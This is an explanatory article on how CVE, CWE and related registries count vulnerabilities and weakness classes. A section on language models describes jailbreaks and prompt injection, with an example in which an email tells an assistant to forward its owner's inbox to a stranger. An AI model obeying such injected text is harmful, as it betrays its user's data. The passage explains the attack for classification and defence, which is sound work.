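# How security and AI vulnerability registries decide what counts as one vulnerability

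## What a vulnerability registry is and what its entries name

A vulnerability registry is a public list of security flaws in computer products that gives each flaw a unique identifier. The best-known registry is CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Its identifiers, such as CVE-2017-0144, contain a year and a serial number. If a software company's patch announcement and a scanning tool's report include the same identifier, an administrator can tell that both concern the same flaw.

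CVE lists individual flaws in particular products. A sister list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), lists types of mistake, and the newer catalogs for artificial intelligence list methods of attack, reports of failures or broad risks. A registry's unit of count is what one entry stands for. This unit differs from list to list, so their totals can't sensibly be compared.

### Why CVE began

In the 1990s, every security tool and vendor named flaws in its own way. Martin, Christey and Baker's *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* lists the names that a dozen organisations used in 1998 for one well-known flaw in phf, a phone-book program for web servers that let outsiders run commands on the machine. Cisco called the flaw "HTTP–cgi-phf", while on the Bugtraq mailing list it was "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Four of the twelve names do not contain "phf", so a text search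 for it would have missed them.

People at MITRE, a not-for-profit research company that serves the US government, set out to fix this because MITRE wanted to join up the tools guarding its own network. Steven Christey, who was shopping for a vulnerability scanner, could not tell whether two products tested for the same things. One was said to scan for 400 vulnerabilities and the other for 200. According to Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009), an article for the registry's tenth anniversary, the two covered about the same number of distinct problems.

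*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999), the paper that proposed CVE, describes a search for flaws in NFS, a system for sharing files across a network. One scanner had 13 separate probes for NFS problems, and all 13 pointed to the same 6 public advisories. A search of one database gave 20 hits, and a search of another gave 4. None of these four numbers showed how many NFS flaws there were, because they are counts of different things. A probe is a test that a scanner runs, and an advisory may bundle several flaws into one notice.

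The proposed remedy, CVE, was deliberately minimal. Each entry would have a unique name and enough description to distinguish it from similar entries. It would have no severity rating or classification, because every extra field would give vendors something else to disagree about. CVE was to link other databases together "and nothing more". Translating directly between every pair of *n* databases takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 mappings, which is 66 for twelve databases, whereas mapping each of the twelve to a shared list takes only twelve.

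Mann and Christey did not expect the mappings to be neat. They proposed that an entry in one list could equal an entry in another, subsume it (cover that flaw and more), or intersect with it. A 1991 advisory on NFS subsumed the flaw that let attackers guess "file handles", the tokens that give access to files, while one scanner's probe for that flaw was equal to it. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, and the same holds for subsumption. It does not hold for intersection, because A and C may have nothing in common even if both overlap B.

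Mann and Christey also saw that someone would have to decide how finely to divide vulnerabilities. Zoologists agree that "species" means a grouping like the grizzly bear, rather than bears in general or the Kodiak subspecies, but "vulnerability" had no agreed level. They placed CVE's entries somewhere between "buffer overflow", a general type of mistake in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and individual faults in particular pieces of software. Existing tools already worked at about that level, so they adopted it as a working convention that they expected to revise.

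According to the CVE Program's *History*, the two presented the idea at a workshop at Purdue University in January 1999, and the public list opened that September with 321 entries. Much of the early work was deciding which reports concerned the same flaw. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations submitted about 8,400 records of older problems. Martin and colleagues report that MITRE's analysts rejected 2,500 of these because they were duplicates or not vulnerabilities, and set aside 5,000 that lacked information or needed further study. The remaining 900 records yielded 563 proposed entries.

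HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), a paper from a research institute of the US Department of Homeland Security, uses "counting" in the CVE program's special sense of deciding whether a report describes one vulnerability, several or none, and so how many identifiers to issue. Analysts make that decision one report at a time, mainly so that a single flaw does not get two names. The yearly total is a by-product of these decisions, but it is often quoted. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, gives a forecast of 96,000 new entries for 2026.

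### Bug, vulnerability, weakness and the words around them

Much of the confusion that CVE's founders faced came from using one word for several things, which a simple example can distinguish. Suppose a company sells a software package that small shops install to take orders online. A customer logs in and opens order 1041, and the page's web address ends in 1041. If the customer changes the number to 1042, the page shows a stranger's name, address and purchases, because the programmer forgot to make it check whose order it was.

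The forgotten check is a bug, which is any mistake that makes software behave differently than it should. It is also a vulnerability, which is an exploitable flaw in a particular product that lets someone violate its security policy, here the unwritten rule that customers see only their own orders. If the same package printed the wrong currency sign, that would be a bug but not a vulnerability, because an attacker would gain nothing from it. HSSEDI drew the line at what an attacker gets from the bug, such as extra privileges or information that was previously out of reach. The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, with harm to confidentiality (secrets get out), integrity (data gets altered) or availability (a service stops working).

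A weakness is a type of mistake, independent of any one product. In the example, it is the failure to check whether a user has permission to see a record. If a clinic's booking system also lacks this check, that is a second vulnerability with the same weakness.

An exploit is a working means of using a vulnerability, such as a short script that runs through the order numbers and saves every page. Two people can write different scripts for the same missing check. The attack technique is the general method, in this case guessing identifiers to reach other people's records, and a description of it need not mention shop software. An incident is an actual event, such as someone running the script against a florist one night and copying the addresses of 4,000 customers. Risk combines how likely a future incident is with how much harm it would do. It varies between shops that run identical software,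 since a shop that deletes its orders after delivery has fewer records to steal.

If 300 shops use the package, six people have each written a script to exploit it, and eleven shops have lost data, then there are one vulnerability, six exploits and eleven incidents. Each shop also has its own risk. Including the clinic's system makes two vulnerabilities, but still one weakness and one technique. All of these figures are correct, and someone could use any of them in a headline as the number of "security problems".

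The databases of the 1990s mixed up vulnerabilities with related things such as probes and exploits. Mann and Christey remarked that the lists inside network scanners were lists of probes, and that the lists inside intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, were closer to lists of exploits. In another database, a vulnerability meant a process for gaining unauthorised access, so that database was also a list of exploits. Companies looking at their own networks tended to think in terms of risk.

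### Who runs the registries and who uses them

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors CVE, and MITRE maintains it. Other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), assign most CVE IDs, each within a stated scope. Many CNAs are software suppliers that number the flaws in their own products. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*, security teams, tool makers and other databases, including the European Union's vulnerability database, rely on these IDs, and the US government has always been CVE's only funder. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that the contract behind CVE nearly ended in 2025.

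MITRE also runs CWE, which began in 2005 as a companion to CVE. Its numbered entries describe weaknesses. Programmers and makers of code-checking tools use them to find or avoid whole classes of mistakes. A CVE record can cite a CWE entry to show the type of mistake that caused the flaw.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) belongs to a different agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It copies each new CVE record within about an hour, and its analysts then add details such as severity scores and affected versions. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) cites about 300,000 unique users in 30 days. The analysts have fallen behind, and in April NIST (2026) announced that they would prioritize CVEs that meet certain criteria, though the database would still list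 every CVE. The NVD's total is not an independent check on CVE's total, because it reflects decisions the numbering authorities have already made.

### Language models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

All of these lists were developed for conventional software, where a flaw is usually in code that a programmer can find and change. Language models don't fit this pattern well. A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer users. The text it receives is called the prompt.

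A model with only the first kind of training will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers try to prevent this partly through safety training. People or other models judge sample answers, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred answers more likely, including refusals of harmful requests. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse. The tendency arises from the same parameters as everything else the model writes, and the model contains no list of forbidden requests that an engineer could correct.

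Many developers also add filters, which are separate programs, often smaller models, that check prompts or answers and block those they classify as harmful. An engineer can replace a filter without changing the main model. This matters for counting vulnerabilities because an attack that evades a filter and one that overcomes safety training defeat different safeguards, even when both produce the same forbidden answer.

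A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is usually the user, who is trying to get around the developer's rules.

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. Suppose an assistant reads its owner's email, and a stranger sends a message that includes a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to another address. When the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the line and obeys. The assistant might properly forward mail for its owner every day, but here the instruction came from a stranger. Roughly, prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that it breaks a limit on whose instructions the model may follow, rather than on what the model may do.

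Prompt injections and jailbreaks overlap, partly because of how models take in text. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any fetched documents as one continuous sequence. Developers mark which part is which and train the model to give some parts more authority than others, but this too is only a learned tendency. A stranger's email can therefore contain a jailbreak that gets the assistant to do something it would have refused to do even for its owner. A customer can also talk a shop's chatbot out of following the shop's instructions. This is a prompt injection because the customer is an untrusted source to the shop, and it is also a jailbreak if the instructions were there as a safeguard. Some writers class jailbreaks as one kind of prompt injection. The same event can therefore fall under either heading or both, depending on who keeps the list.

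With the shop software, ten customers might report ten different order numbers that showed them a stranger's details. The programmer adds the missing check and all ten stop working, which shows that these were ten reports of one vulnerability. Now suppose ten people use ten different prompts to get the same language model to write something it should have refused. Four of the prompts look like variations on a single trick. Two seem to have got past the filter rather than the model, and one also works on a competitor's model. The developer retrains the model and seven of the ten prompts stop working, but nobody can trace this to any particular change in the parameters. It is unclear whether the ten people found one flaw, ten, or some number in between.

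## Individual vulnerabilities: how CVE tells one from several

When a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) receives a report of a security flaw, it has to decide how many CVE IDs to issue. The current procedure is in version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's Operational Rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026. The CNA first determines whether the report describes a vulnerability. It then counts the vulnerabilities, mainly by considering which flaws a programmer could fix without fixing the others.

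In the CVE rules, MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a free choice. Most of the rules on how many vulnerabilities to count are recommendations. The CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that applies them is often the maker of the product, because rule 4.2.1 gives the CNA whose scope fits best the first chance to assign an ID. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root takes over the decision.

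### Whether there is a vulnerability

CVE's definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses and any other set of conditions or behaviours that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A CNA can therefore assign an ID without identifying a faulty line of code or a written policy that the flaw breaks.

Rule 4.1.2 excludes bugs that have no effect on security, such as the wrong currency sign in the shop package. Under other rules, an insecure factory setting should count as a vulnerability if it would surprise users or gives an attacker direct access, but a CNA may decide not to count one that is widely known and consistently documented. The theft of a laptop does not count, but if the laptop is supposed to erase its data after several failed logins, a thief's ability to prevent that does. Flooding a website with traffic is not a vulnerability, though the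 lack of a common defence against floods may be one. Rule 4.1.6, which is relevant to jailbreaks, generally excludes ways around detection methods that are imperfect by nature.

A product can also become vulnerable without any change to its code. Under rule 4.1.13, a CNA may recognise a new vulnerability when faster computers make an old cryptographic algorithm insecure, or when attitudes towards unencrypted protocols change. CNAs may not decide any of these questions based only on the type of technology, so AI products have no blanket exemption.

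If a supplier determines that its own product has a vulnerability, the current rules recommend that CNAs agree, whereas the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) required them to. The decision is harder when the supplier denies the flaw, because the CNA then needs to know what the product is supposed to permit. HSSEDI estimated in 2016 that about 15 percent of the IDs assigned by MITRE required this kind of investigation, and proposed that CNAs could instead accept a claim if someone had demonstrated harm. As of January 2018, MITRE's *CVE Counting Rules* let CNAs choose either approach.

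The standard in the current rules is "reasonable evidence". Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should assign an ID, so that people at least have a name for the problem.

### Flaws that a programmer could repair separately

Rule 4.1.9 recommends that CNAs consider whether the flaws in a report are independently fixable, and rule 4.2.11 recommends that they give each independently fixable vulnerability its own ID. The CVE Program's 2020 rules define a vulnerability as independently fixable if "it can be fixed such that it does not fix any other reported vulnerabilities".

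MITRE made explicit in its 2018 counting rules that separate repairs only have to be possible, even if the vendor fixes the bugs together. Suppose the shop package lacks an ownership check on its invoice page as well as its order page. A programmer could add either check without the other, so there are two vulnerabilities, even if the company repairs both in one update.

Sometimes two mistakes cause harm only in combination. For example, a program may calculate how much memory it needs and get a number too large for the space that holds it, so the number wraps round to a small one. After this integer overflow, the program sets aside too little memory, and a buffer overflow follows. If the buffer overflow occurs only when the integer overflow does, rule 4.1.10 recommends treating the two as one vulnerability, and rule 4.2.15 forbids a second ID for a vulnerability that is "fully interdependent"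 with another. MITRE (2014) had already explained in guidance for CNAs that an integer overflow of this sort is, on its own, just an incorrect calculation.

Two flaws can be independent even when an attacker uses one to reach the other. Suppose one flaw in a company's personnel system lets an outsider log in as an ordinary employee, and a second lets any employee read the payroll. The outsider needs both, but a dishonest employee needs only the second, which would remain if the first were fixed. Each flaw should therefore have its own ID. The 2014 guidance includes a contrasting case, in which anyone can call a website's administrator function and use it to plant a malicious script in a page. Administrators are allowed to put scripts in pages, so the only flaw is that outsiders can act as administrators, and the case gets one ID.

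### Code and designs that several products share

Many software products use the same libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code. If several products are vulnerable because they share faulty code, rule 4.2.13 allows only one CVE ID for all of them. If they have similar flaws in code they don't share, each product should get its own ID.

The 2020 rules describe shared code as an exception to the main test. Each company that uses the code has to update its own product, so the flaws are in a sense independently fixable, but the CNA still treats them as one vulnerability. A company that replaces a faulty library in its product hasn't discovered a new vulnerability either, and under rule 4.1.11 it is to cite the library's existing ID.

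Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or follow its specification, such as a protocol standard. The CNA has to find out whether the function or specification can be used securely. If it can, each implementation that uses it insecurely has its own vulnerability. If it can't, the vulnerability is in the function or specification itself, and one ID covers every product built on it.

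Two older examples show the first of these outcomes. HSSEDI mentions `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits in the space provided. Programmers know this and are expected to check, so the fault is in each program that doesn't. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), a draft explanation of its counting practice, reports that more than 20 file-transfer servers had a buffer overflow in how they handled the user name. Servers can follow the protocol without making this mistake, so those with separate code would each get an ID today.

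### What a CNA does when it cannot tell

CNAs often lack the information for these decisions. If a CNA is uncertain whether two issues are independently fixable, it should assign a single ID (rule 4.2.12). But it should assign different IDs if it is uncertain whether two products share the vulnerable code (rule 4.2.13) or whether a specification has a secure use.

A plausible reason for the difference is that treating two flaws as one does less harm within a product than across products. A customer usually repairs two flaws in one product by installing the same update. Two products may have different owners, and an owner who sees an ID that names only the other product may not realise they need to act. But separate IDs can waste effort. HSSEDI warned that when nobody had investigated whether products shared code, users would spend time on flaws they had already dealt with under another ID.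 Because of the difference, poor information tends to lower the count within a product and raise it across products.

Even with good information, CNAs have considerable freedom. Under Rule 4.4, they are expected to use judgment about how many vulnerabilities there are and how finely to divide them ("vulnerability abstraction"), including how to interpret "independently fixable". *The CVE program’s new rules*, a commentary by the security company Semgrep, calls the definition of "independently fixable" too vague to be useful.

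At least one CNA has published a different reading of "independently fixable." The checklist in the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE criteria* applies the term to an issue that a change in the affected product can address without relying on external factors. This test helps the foundation decide whether a flaw belongs to the product, but not whether two flaws in the product count as one.

### Incomplete fixes and corrected numbers

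The number of CVE IDs can change after the first assignment. A supplier may issue a fix that blocks the reported attack but not a close variation on it. Under rule 4.2.8, the CNA may treat the remaining flaw as a new vulnerability, and may give it a new ID or keep the old one. Two CNAs could therefore both follow the rules and assign different numbers of IDs after the same incomplete fix.

The 2014 guidance was firmer. A variant that still worked in the repaired version normally got a new ID, because it affected different versions from the original. So did a flaw that a supplier had fixed and later reintroduced by mistake. Customers would have linked the old ID to a patch they had already installed, so MITRE used a new one to show them that there was something else to do.

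CNAs may also merge or split IDs, under rules 4.5.3.8 and 4.5.3.9. After a merger, the CNA must reject the redundant IDs, and in choosing which to keep it should consider when each appeared and how widely people use it. MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, from January 2018, set out a fixed order of criteria for this choice. Analysts kept the most commonly cited ID, which they identified roughly by comparing search-engine results. If none clearly led, they preferred the ID used by the most authoritative source, with vendors ahead of coordinators and researchers, then the one that had been public longest, and finally the one with the lowest number. Each rejected entry pointed to the ID that was kept. When MITRE split an entry, the original ID stayed with the flaw people most often associated with it.

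Under the same procedure, MITRE kept both IDs when they were partial duplicates. For example, if one ID covered a flaw in versions 1 to 3 of a product and a second, less widely used ID covered the same flaw in versions 3 to 5, the first ID retained all three of its versions, the second retained only versions 4 and 5, and a note connected them. The vulnerability still had two IDs because removing one would have disrupted the records of people who relied on it.

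### Counting by type, before 2016

Independent fixability is a fairly recent test. Christey (2013) recalled in *CVE abstraction choices and the Linux kernel* that MITRE tried to give every vulnerability a unique ID in CVE's first couple of years. The attempt failed because many reports lacked the detail to show how many vulnerabilities there were. In other cases, MITRE settled on a number, and two weeks later new details suggested a different one.

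MITRE's analysts began to group flaws by facts that they could usually learn early and that seldom changed. MITRE's 2005 draft gives the main rules. Analysts assigned separate IDs to bugs of different types, and to bugs of the same type that affected different versions. They gave a single ID to bugs of the same type that affected the same versions. They did not split a bug just because it affected several products that shared code.

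The draft illustrates the alternatives with five imaginary bugs in one program. Three are buffer overflows and two are SQL injections, in which a program puts a user's text into a database command and the database runs part of that text as instructions. The bugs are spread over two versions and three input fields. An analyst could reasonably issue one ID for the whole report, two if the bugs are grouped by type or by version, three if they are grouped by input field, or five if each bug gets its own. CVE grouped them by both type and version, which gave four.

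Merging could put many flaws under one CVE number. A 2004 entry for Php-Nuke, a program for running websites, lists eleven separate inputs vulnerable to cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in another visitor's browser. According to a status note from CVE (2002), the description of a merged entry listed the individual instances if they were known, but some sources mentioned only "multiple buffer overflows".

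That unevenness was also an argument for merging. The 2005 draft compares an entry for a chat program, which names six faulty functions, with one for an image library, which mentions only multiple integer overflows. Each report got one ID, so the number of IDs did not depend on how much the person reporting the flaws chose to reveal.

The number of IDs also depended on who reported the flaws and when, which had little to do with the code. The 2014 guidance gives the example of two SQL injections in separate parts of one product, each with its own patch. It acknowledges that these are clearly different bugs but gives them one ID. They would have received two if people from different organisations had reported them. HSSEDI adds that analysts treated several reports published by one person within 48 hours as a single report, so five flaws of the same type published one after another in a day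 could share an ID.

An entry under this system often covered all the flaws of one type that one party had reported in particular versions of a product. CVE was already an instance-level list because its entries were tied to products, but many of those entries described a small class of flaws rather than a single flaw.

Christey defended the arrangement as a compromise between two groups of users. Many system administrators want to know which update to install and do not care how many bugs it fixes. Companies and volunteers who package Linux, the open-source operating system, had come to use CVE IDs as names for single bugs. Christey's message was prompted by a dispute over about 20 information leaks in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, that shared one ID. One of the packagers had agreed that this was not right. Christey answered that an ID for every bug would produce too many IDs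 for everyone else, and proposed dividing the leaks by the part of the kernel they affected, which would have given about 11 IDs.

### The change to independent fixability

Three years later, HSSEDI recommended no longer using a flaw's type to decide whether to count one vulnerability or several. In its paper, HSSEDI argued that people in security had never agreed on what a type was, since they could classify a flaw by its cause, its effect or the method of attack. Christey had run into this problem with the kernel leaks. An information leak is a consequence that several kinds of mistake can produce, so even the group of 20 might have needed splitting by type.

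Finding the true type also took extensive research, which many of those involved were unwilling to do. HSSEDI also thought the idea was outdated. When CVE began, few people knew much about writing secure software. A programmer who had never considered that input might be too long could be said to have made one conceptual mistake, even if it led to many buffer overflows. By 2016, analysts often saw a buffer overflow as one link in a chain of errors, or as the final effect of an unrelated mistake in the code.

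HSSEDI expected the new test to cut the time needed to assign an ID by about 10 percent. It also expected people requesting IDs to understand the system better, because separate repairs were closer to how developers already worked. But it predicted that entries might contain less technical detail, so administrators who started their research with CVE would have to look elsewhere. The section on this change has no estimate of how many more IDs it would create.

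The proposal also reversed the default for unclear cases. Under the old method, analysts created a separate ID for each reported vulnerability when they could not establish the relevant facts. HSSEDI proposed a single ID when fixability was unclear, and this is now rule 4.2.12.

The CVE team adopted the idea quickly. Coffin (2016), in *Rough Drafts of CVE Counting Documents*, told the program's board in July that "independently fixable" seemed to make many of the older counting decisions obsolete. The team was then drafting an extra step to sort uncertain cases by the kind of report they came from. The counting rules of January 2018 do not include that step. Under those rules, CNAs group bugs that cannot be fixed independently, and also group them when unsure whether they can be. Jericho (2017), in *2017 end of year reports based on CVE data*, had meanwhile objected that the new counting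 would radically increase the number of IDs and confuse ordinary organisations tracking flaws.

In 2020 the rules forbade CNAs from putting two independently fixable vulnerabilities under one ID, but rule 4.2.11 now only recommends separate IDs. The current rules also forbid applying rule changes to existing records. CNAs may still split an old entry, but they have no general duty to review the merged ones, so the list contains entries made under both sets of rules.

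### Six findings in one product

An invented example shows how far the old and new rules can diverge. A researcher examines version 3.2 of a theatre ticketing program and reports six findings to its maker. Five are SQL injections, and the sixth is a path traversal, which lets a user reach private files by requesting a file name that points outside the intended folder.

Three of the SQL injections are in separate pieces of code, and each needs its own patch. The other two are on the seat map and the printed ticket. Both pages look up a seat with the same faulty function, so one patch fixes both. All six findings affect the same version.

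| Finding | Where the repair goes | ID under the old rule | ID under the present rule | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Search page | Search code | 1 | 1 | SQL injection |
| B. Booking page | Booking code | 1 | 2 | SQL injection |
| C. Refund page | Refund code | 1 | 3 | SQL injection |
| D. Seat map | Seat function | 1 | 4 | SQL injection |
| E. Printed ticket | Seat function | 1 | 4 | SQL injection |
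| F. Poster download | Download code | 2 | 5 | Path traversal |
| **Total** | **5 repairs** | **2 IDs** | **5 IDs** | **2 classes** |

These findings would get two IDs under the old rule, because there are two types of bug, but they get five under the present rule, because they can be fixed in five separate repairs. CWE, the list of weaknesses, also has two classes for them, but those classes apply to any product, whereas the old IDs would have covered only this program.

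The old total would have been three if one researcher had reported A, B and C and a researcher from another organisation had reported D, E and F, because the SQL injections would have been split between them. The present total would still be five.

Missing detail affects the total more under the current rule than under the old one. Suppose the report mentions only "multiple SQL injections and a path traversal", and the CNA has no access to the code. The CNA cannot tell whether the SQL injections are independently fixable, so it should give them one ID. The path traversal gets another, which makes two in total, the same as under the old rule.

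Suppose a cinema company's program has the same problem when it looks up seats. If the company copied the theatre program's function, ID 4 covers both products and there are still five IDs. If its programmers wrote their own function and made the same mistake, the cinema program needs a sixth ID. It should also get a sixth if the CNA cannot find out whether the two companies share the code. There are still two CWE classes in all three cases.

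Alternatively, both companies may have taken the function from a public library whose instructions tell programmers to clean up any text before passing it in. The function can then be used securely, and the fault lies with the programs that ignored the instructions, so each product needs its own ID. The theatre's programmers could also add the missing step to the seat map but not to the printed ticket, which makes D and E look like two vulnerabilities. That brings the total for both products to seven. The attacker's options are the same as before, and the count differs only because the CNA believes the repair belongs in a different place.

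### Where the test becomes difficult

Repairs depend on how programmers arrange their code. The theatre program has one ID for D and E because both pages call a single function. If each page had its own copy of that function, someone could fix one copy and miss the other, and a literal reading of rule 4.2.11 would give two IDs. Rule 4.2.13 makes an exception for code shared across products, so copies in two different products get only one ID, but no similar exception covers copies within a product. A program that shares one function can therefore be counted as having fewer vulnerabilities than a program that copies it, even if both expose their users to the same attacks.

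A supplier may also release many fixes in one patch. This should not change the number of IDs, since rule 4.2.7 recommends assigning them to vulnerabilities, not to fixes. But if the supplier keeps its code private, an outsider may see that a patch stopped six attacks without being able to tell whether it corrected one mistake or six. An outside CNA that can't tell should assign one ID, whereas the supplier, which knows what it changed, might assign several.

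The theatre company could also redesign how its whole program communicates with the database, so that a customer's text can never become part of a command. That would remove all five SQL injections, along with any that nobody had found. But the number of IDs would stay the same, because the smaller repairs were still possible.

Sometimes the only known remedy is a drastic change. The CVE Program's 2020 description of vulnerabilities included removing an entire protocol or function among the possible remedies. If a feature has three flaws and engineers know no fix short of removing it, they cannot fix the flaws separately, so one ID should cover all three. If someone later finds a way to fix one of the flaws on its own, the CNA could split the entry, even though the product itself has not changed.

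Other flaws have no available repair. CNAs should still assign them IDs under rule 4.2.7, and rule 4.2.17 extends this to products whose makers no longer issue fixes. The test usually still works, because an engineer can describe a repair even if nobody will make it. Suppose an electronic door lock has two flaws in a program permanently burned into a chip. Nobody can change the locks already installed, but the designer can write a separate correction for each flaw in the next model, so there are two vulnerabilities.

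Counting is hardest when nobody knows what a fix would look like. A CNA then cannot establish that one flaw could be fixed without the other, and the recommendation for uncertain cases is to assign a single ID. Taken literally, this would put any number of flaws in one product under the same ID, even if they were quite different. The CNA could use its judgment and assign separate IDs, but to do so consistently it would need another way to tell the flaws apart, such as the type of mistake or the method of attack. CVE stopped counting by type partly because analysts could not agree on what the types were.

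## Weakness classes: how CWE groups types of mistake

CWE is a list of types of mistake, so its maintainers must decide what counts as a type. They describe mistakes at several levels of detail, with narrow entries inside broader ones. The number of classes in a set of flaws therefore depends on which level someone uses to count them.

### One mistake at four levels

Suppose the theatre ticketing program has a box where a manager can type a discount rule, such as half price on Tuesdays, and it runs whatever the manager types as code. Anyone who can reach that box can type other instructions, and the program will run them. Programmers call this eval injection, after `eval`, a function in several programming languages that runs text as code.

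CWE has an entry for this mistake at each of its four levels. Several descriptions use the word "neutralize", which means to remove or make harmless any text that another component would treat as an instruction.

| Level | CWE entry | The mistake it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | CWE-707, improper neutralization | Failing to make data safe before using it or passing it on |
| Class | CWE-74, injection | Passing outside text to another component, such as a database or browser, without neutralizing it |
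| Base | CWE-94, code injection | Building program code from outside text without neutralizing it |
| Variant | CWE-95, eval injection | Giving outside text to `eval` or a similar function without neutralizing it |

Pillars are the most abstract entries in CWE. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* distinguishes the three levels below them (class, base and variant) by how many "dimensions" of the mistake an entry specifies. The dimensions are behavior, property, technology, language and resource. A class typically specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

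These ranges overlap, so someone has to judge whether an entry with two dimensions is a class or a base, and whether one with three is a base or a variant. CWE 5.0, which MITRE released on 28 October 2026, has a new field for each entry's dimensions, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

A base-level entry should also have enough detail to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the mistake. A programmer who reads about code injection can search a program for places where outside text becomes code. A comparable search for "improper neutralization" would be impractical, because almost every program handles outside data in hundreds of places.

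### Chains and composites

Some vulnerabilities involve more than one weakness. MITRE defines a chain as a set of weaknesses that must be reachable one after another to produce an exploitable vulnerability. For example, an integer overflow can lead to a buffer overflow. CVE counts the two errors as one vulnerability when the second depends on the first, but CWE has an entry for each error and a third, CWE-680, for the chain. A single CVE ID can therefore correspond to three CWE entries.

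In a composite, all the weaknesses must be present at the same time. One example is CWE-61, which concerns symbolic links on Unix systems, file names that lead to other files. Suppose a program saves temporary notes under a predictable name, in a folder where any user can create files, and pauses briefly between checking the name and writing to it. An attacker who creates a link with that name during the pause can make the program overwrite a different file. The attack fails if the name is unpredictable, the folder is closed to other users, or there is no pause, so any of the three mistakes could correctly be blamed for the vulnerability.

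### How the level changes the number of classes

The six findings in the theatre program belonged to two classes, SQL injection and path traversal. The discount rule is a seventh finding and adds a third class, code injection, at the base level. But SQL injection and code injection are both forms of injection (CWE-74), so someone who counts at that level finds only two classes.

Counting at a lower level can have the opposite effect. Path traversal has more than a dozen variants, which differ in the characters an attacker uses to write the file name. If the theatre's poster page accepts all these spellings, its one missing check matches more than a dozen entries. A programmer could still fix it with one change, and CVE would give it one ID.

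A weakness in the hierarchy can also have more than one parent. Code injection belongs both to the injection class and to a class for poor control of code that a program creates or changes as it runs, and these classes are under different pillars. A chart of vulnerabilities by pillar would therefore count code injection twice unless its maker had a rule for choosing one parent.

CWE 5.0 has 956 weaknesses, ten of which are pillars. The full list has 1,477 entries because it also includes views, which select entries for particular readers, and groupings, which collect weaknesses that have something in common. MITRE called groupings "categories" until this release, when it renamed them because people confused them with classes.

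Even the figure of 956 mixes levels, since it counts broad entries along with the narrower ones inside them. MITRE's view of AI-related weaknesses does the same, so the 17 weaknesses it listed in April 2026 are not 17 separate kinds of mistake. It includes command injection (CWE-77), in which outside text changes a command that the program sends to another component, and two narrower forms of it. It also includes code injection and its narrower form, eval injection.

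### Which entry a CVE record should cite

Mapping a CVE record means adding a CWE entry to it. MITRE labels each CWE entry to show whether people should use it for mapping. The base level is a preferred level, according to the mapping notes that CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, reproduces in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. MITRE prohibits mapping to views and groupings because they are not weaknesses.

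MITRE discourages mapping to pillars. A record that cites only a pillar gives a developer little idea of what to look for in other programs. Such records also distort counts of the narrower classes. If half of all SQL injections were mapped only to "improper neutralization", SQL injection would look half as common as it is.

People cite pillars anyway. GCVE's *Protection Mechanism Failure*, a page in a European vulnerability database, lists 1,368 CVE records that cite CWE-693, a pillar for products whose defences are missing or badly used. The summary of one record, from October 2026, describes a flaw in the archive program PeaZip as path traversal and gives the number of the base entry, CWE-22. The record may cite both entries, since a CVE record can cite several, but the pillar adds nothing that a programmer could use.

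A broad entry can still be the most honest choice. If a supplier announces only that an attacker can bypass a product's protection, an outsider who picks a more specific base entry is guessing, and the guess will look like an established fact to anyone who later counts the records.

### From records to a ranking: the CWE Top 25

Each year MITRE publishes the CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses, which ranks weaknesses by how many recent CVE records cite them and how severe those vulnerabilities are. Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each vulnerability from 0 to 10. MITRE's formula puts frequency and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies them:

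- Frequency = (records citing this weakness − fewest records for any weakness) ÷ (most records for any weakness − fewest records for any weakness)
- Severity = (average CVSS score of this weakness's records − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)
- Score = frequency × severity × 100

The following invented data set has three weaknesses. The lowest CVSS score of any record is 2 and the highest is 10.

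| Weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 120 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 45 |
| SQL injection | 70 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 40 |
| Code injection | 20 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0 |

For SQL injection, the frequency is (70 − 20) ÷ (120 − 20), or 0.5, and the severity is (8.4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.8. Cross-site scripting ranks first, although its vulnerabilities are the mildest on average. Code injection has the most severe vulnerabilities, but it scores zero because it is the rarest weakness, and the rarest weakness always has a frequency of zero.

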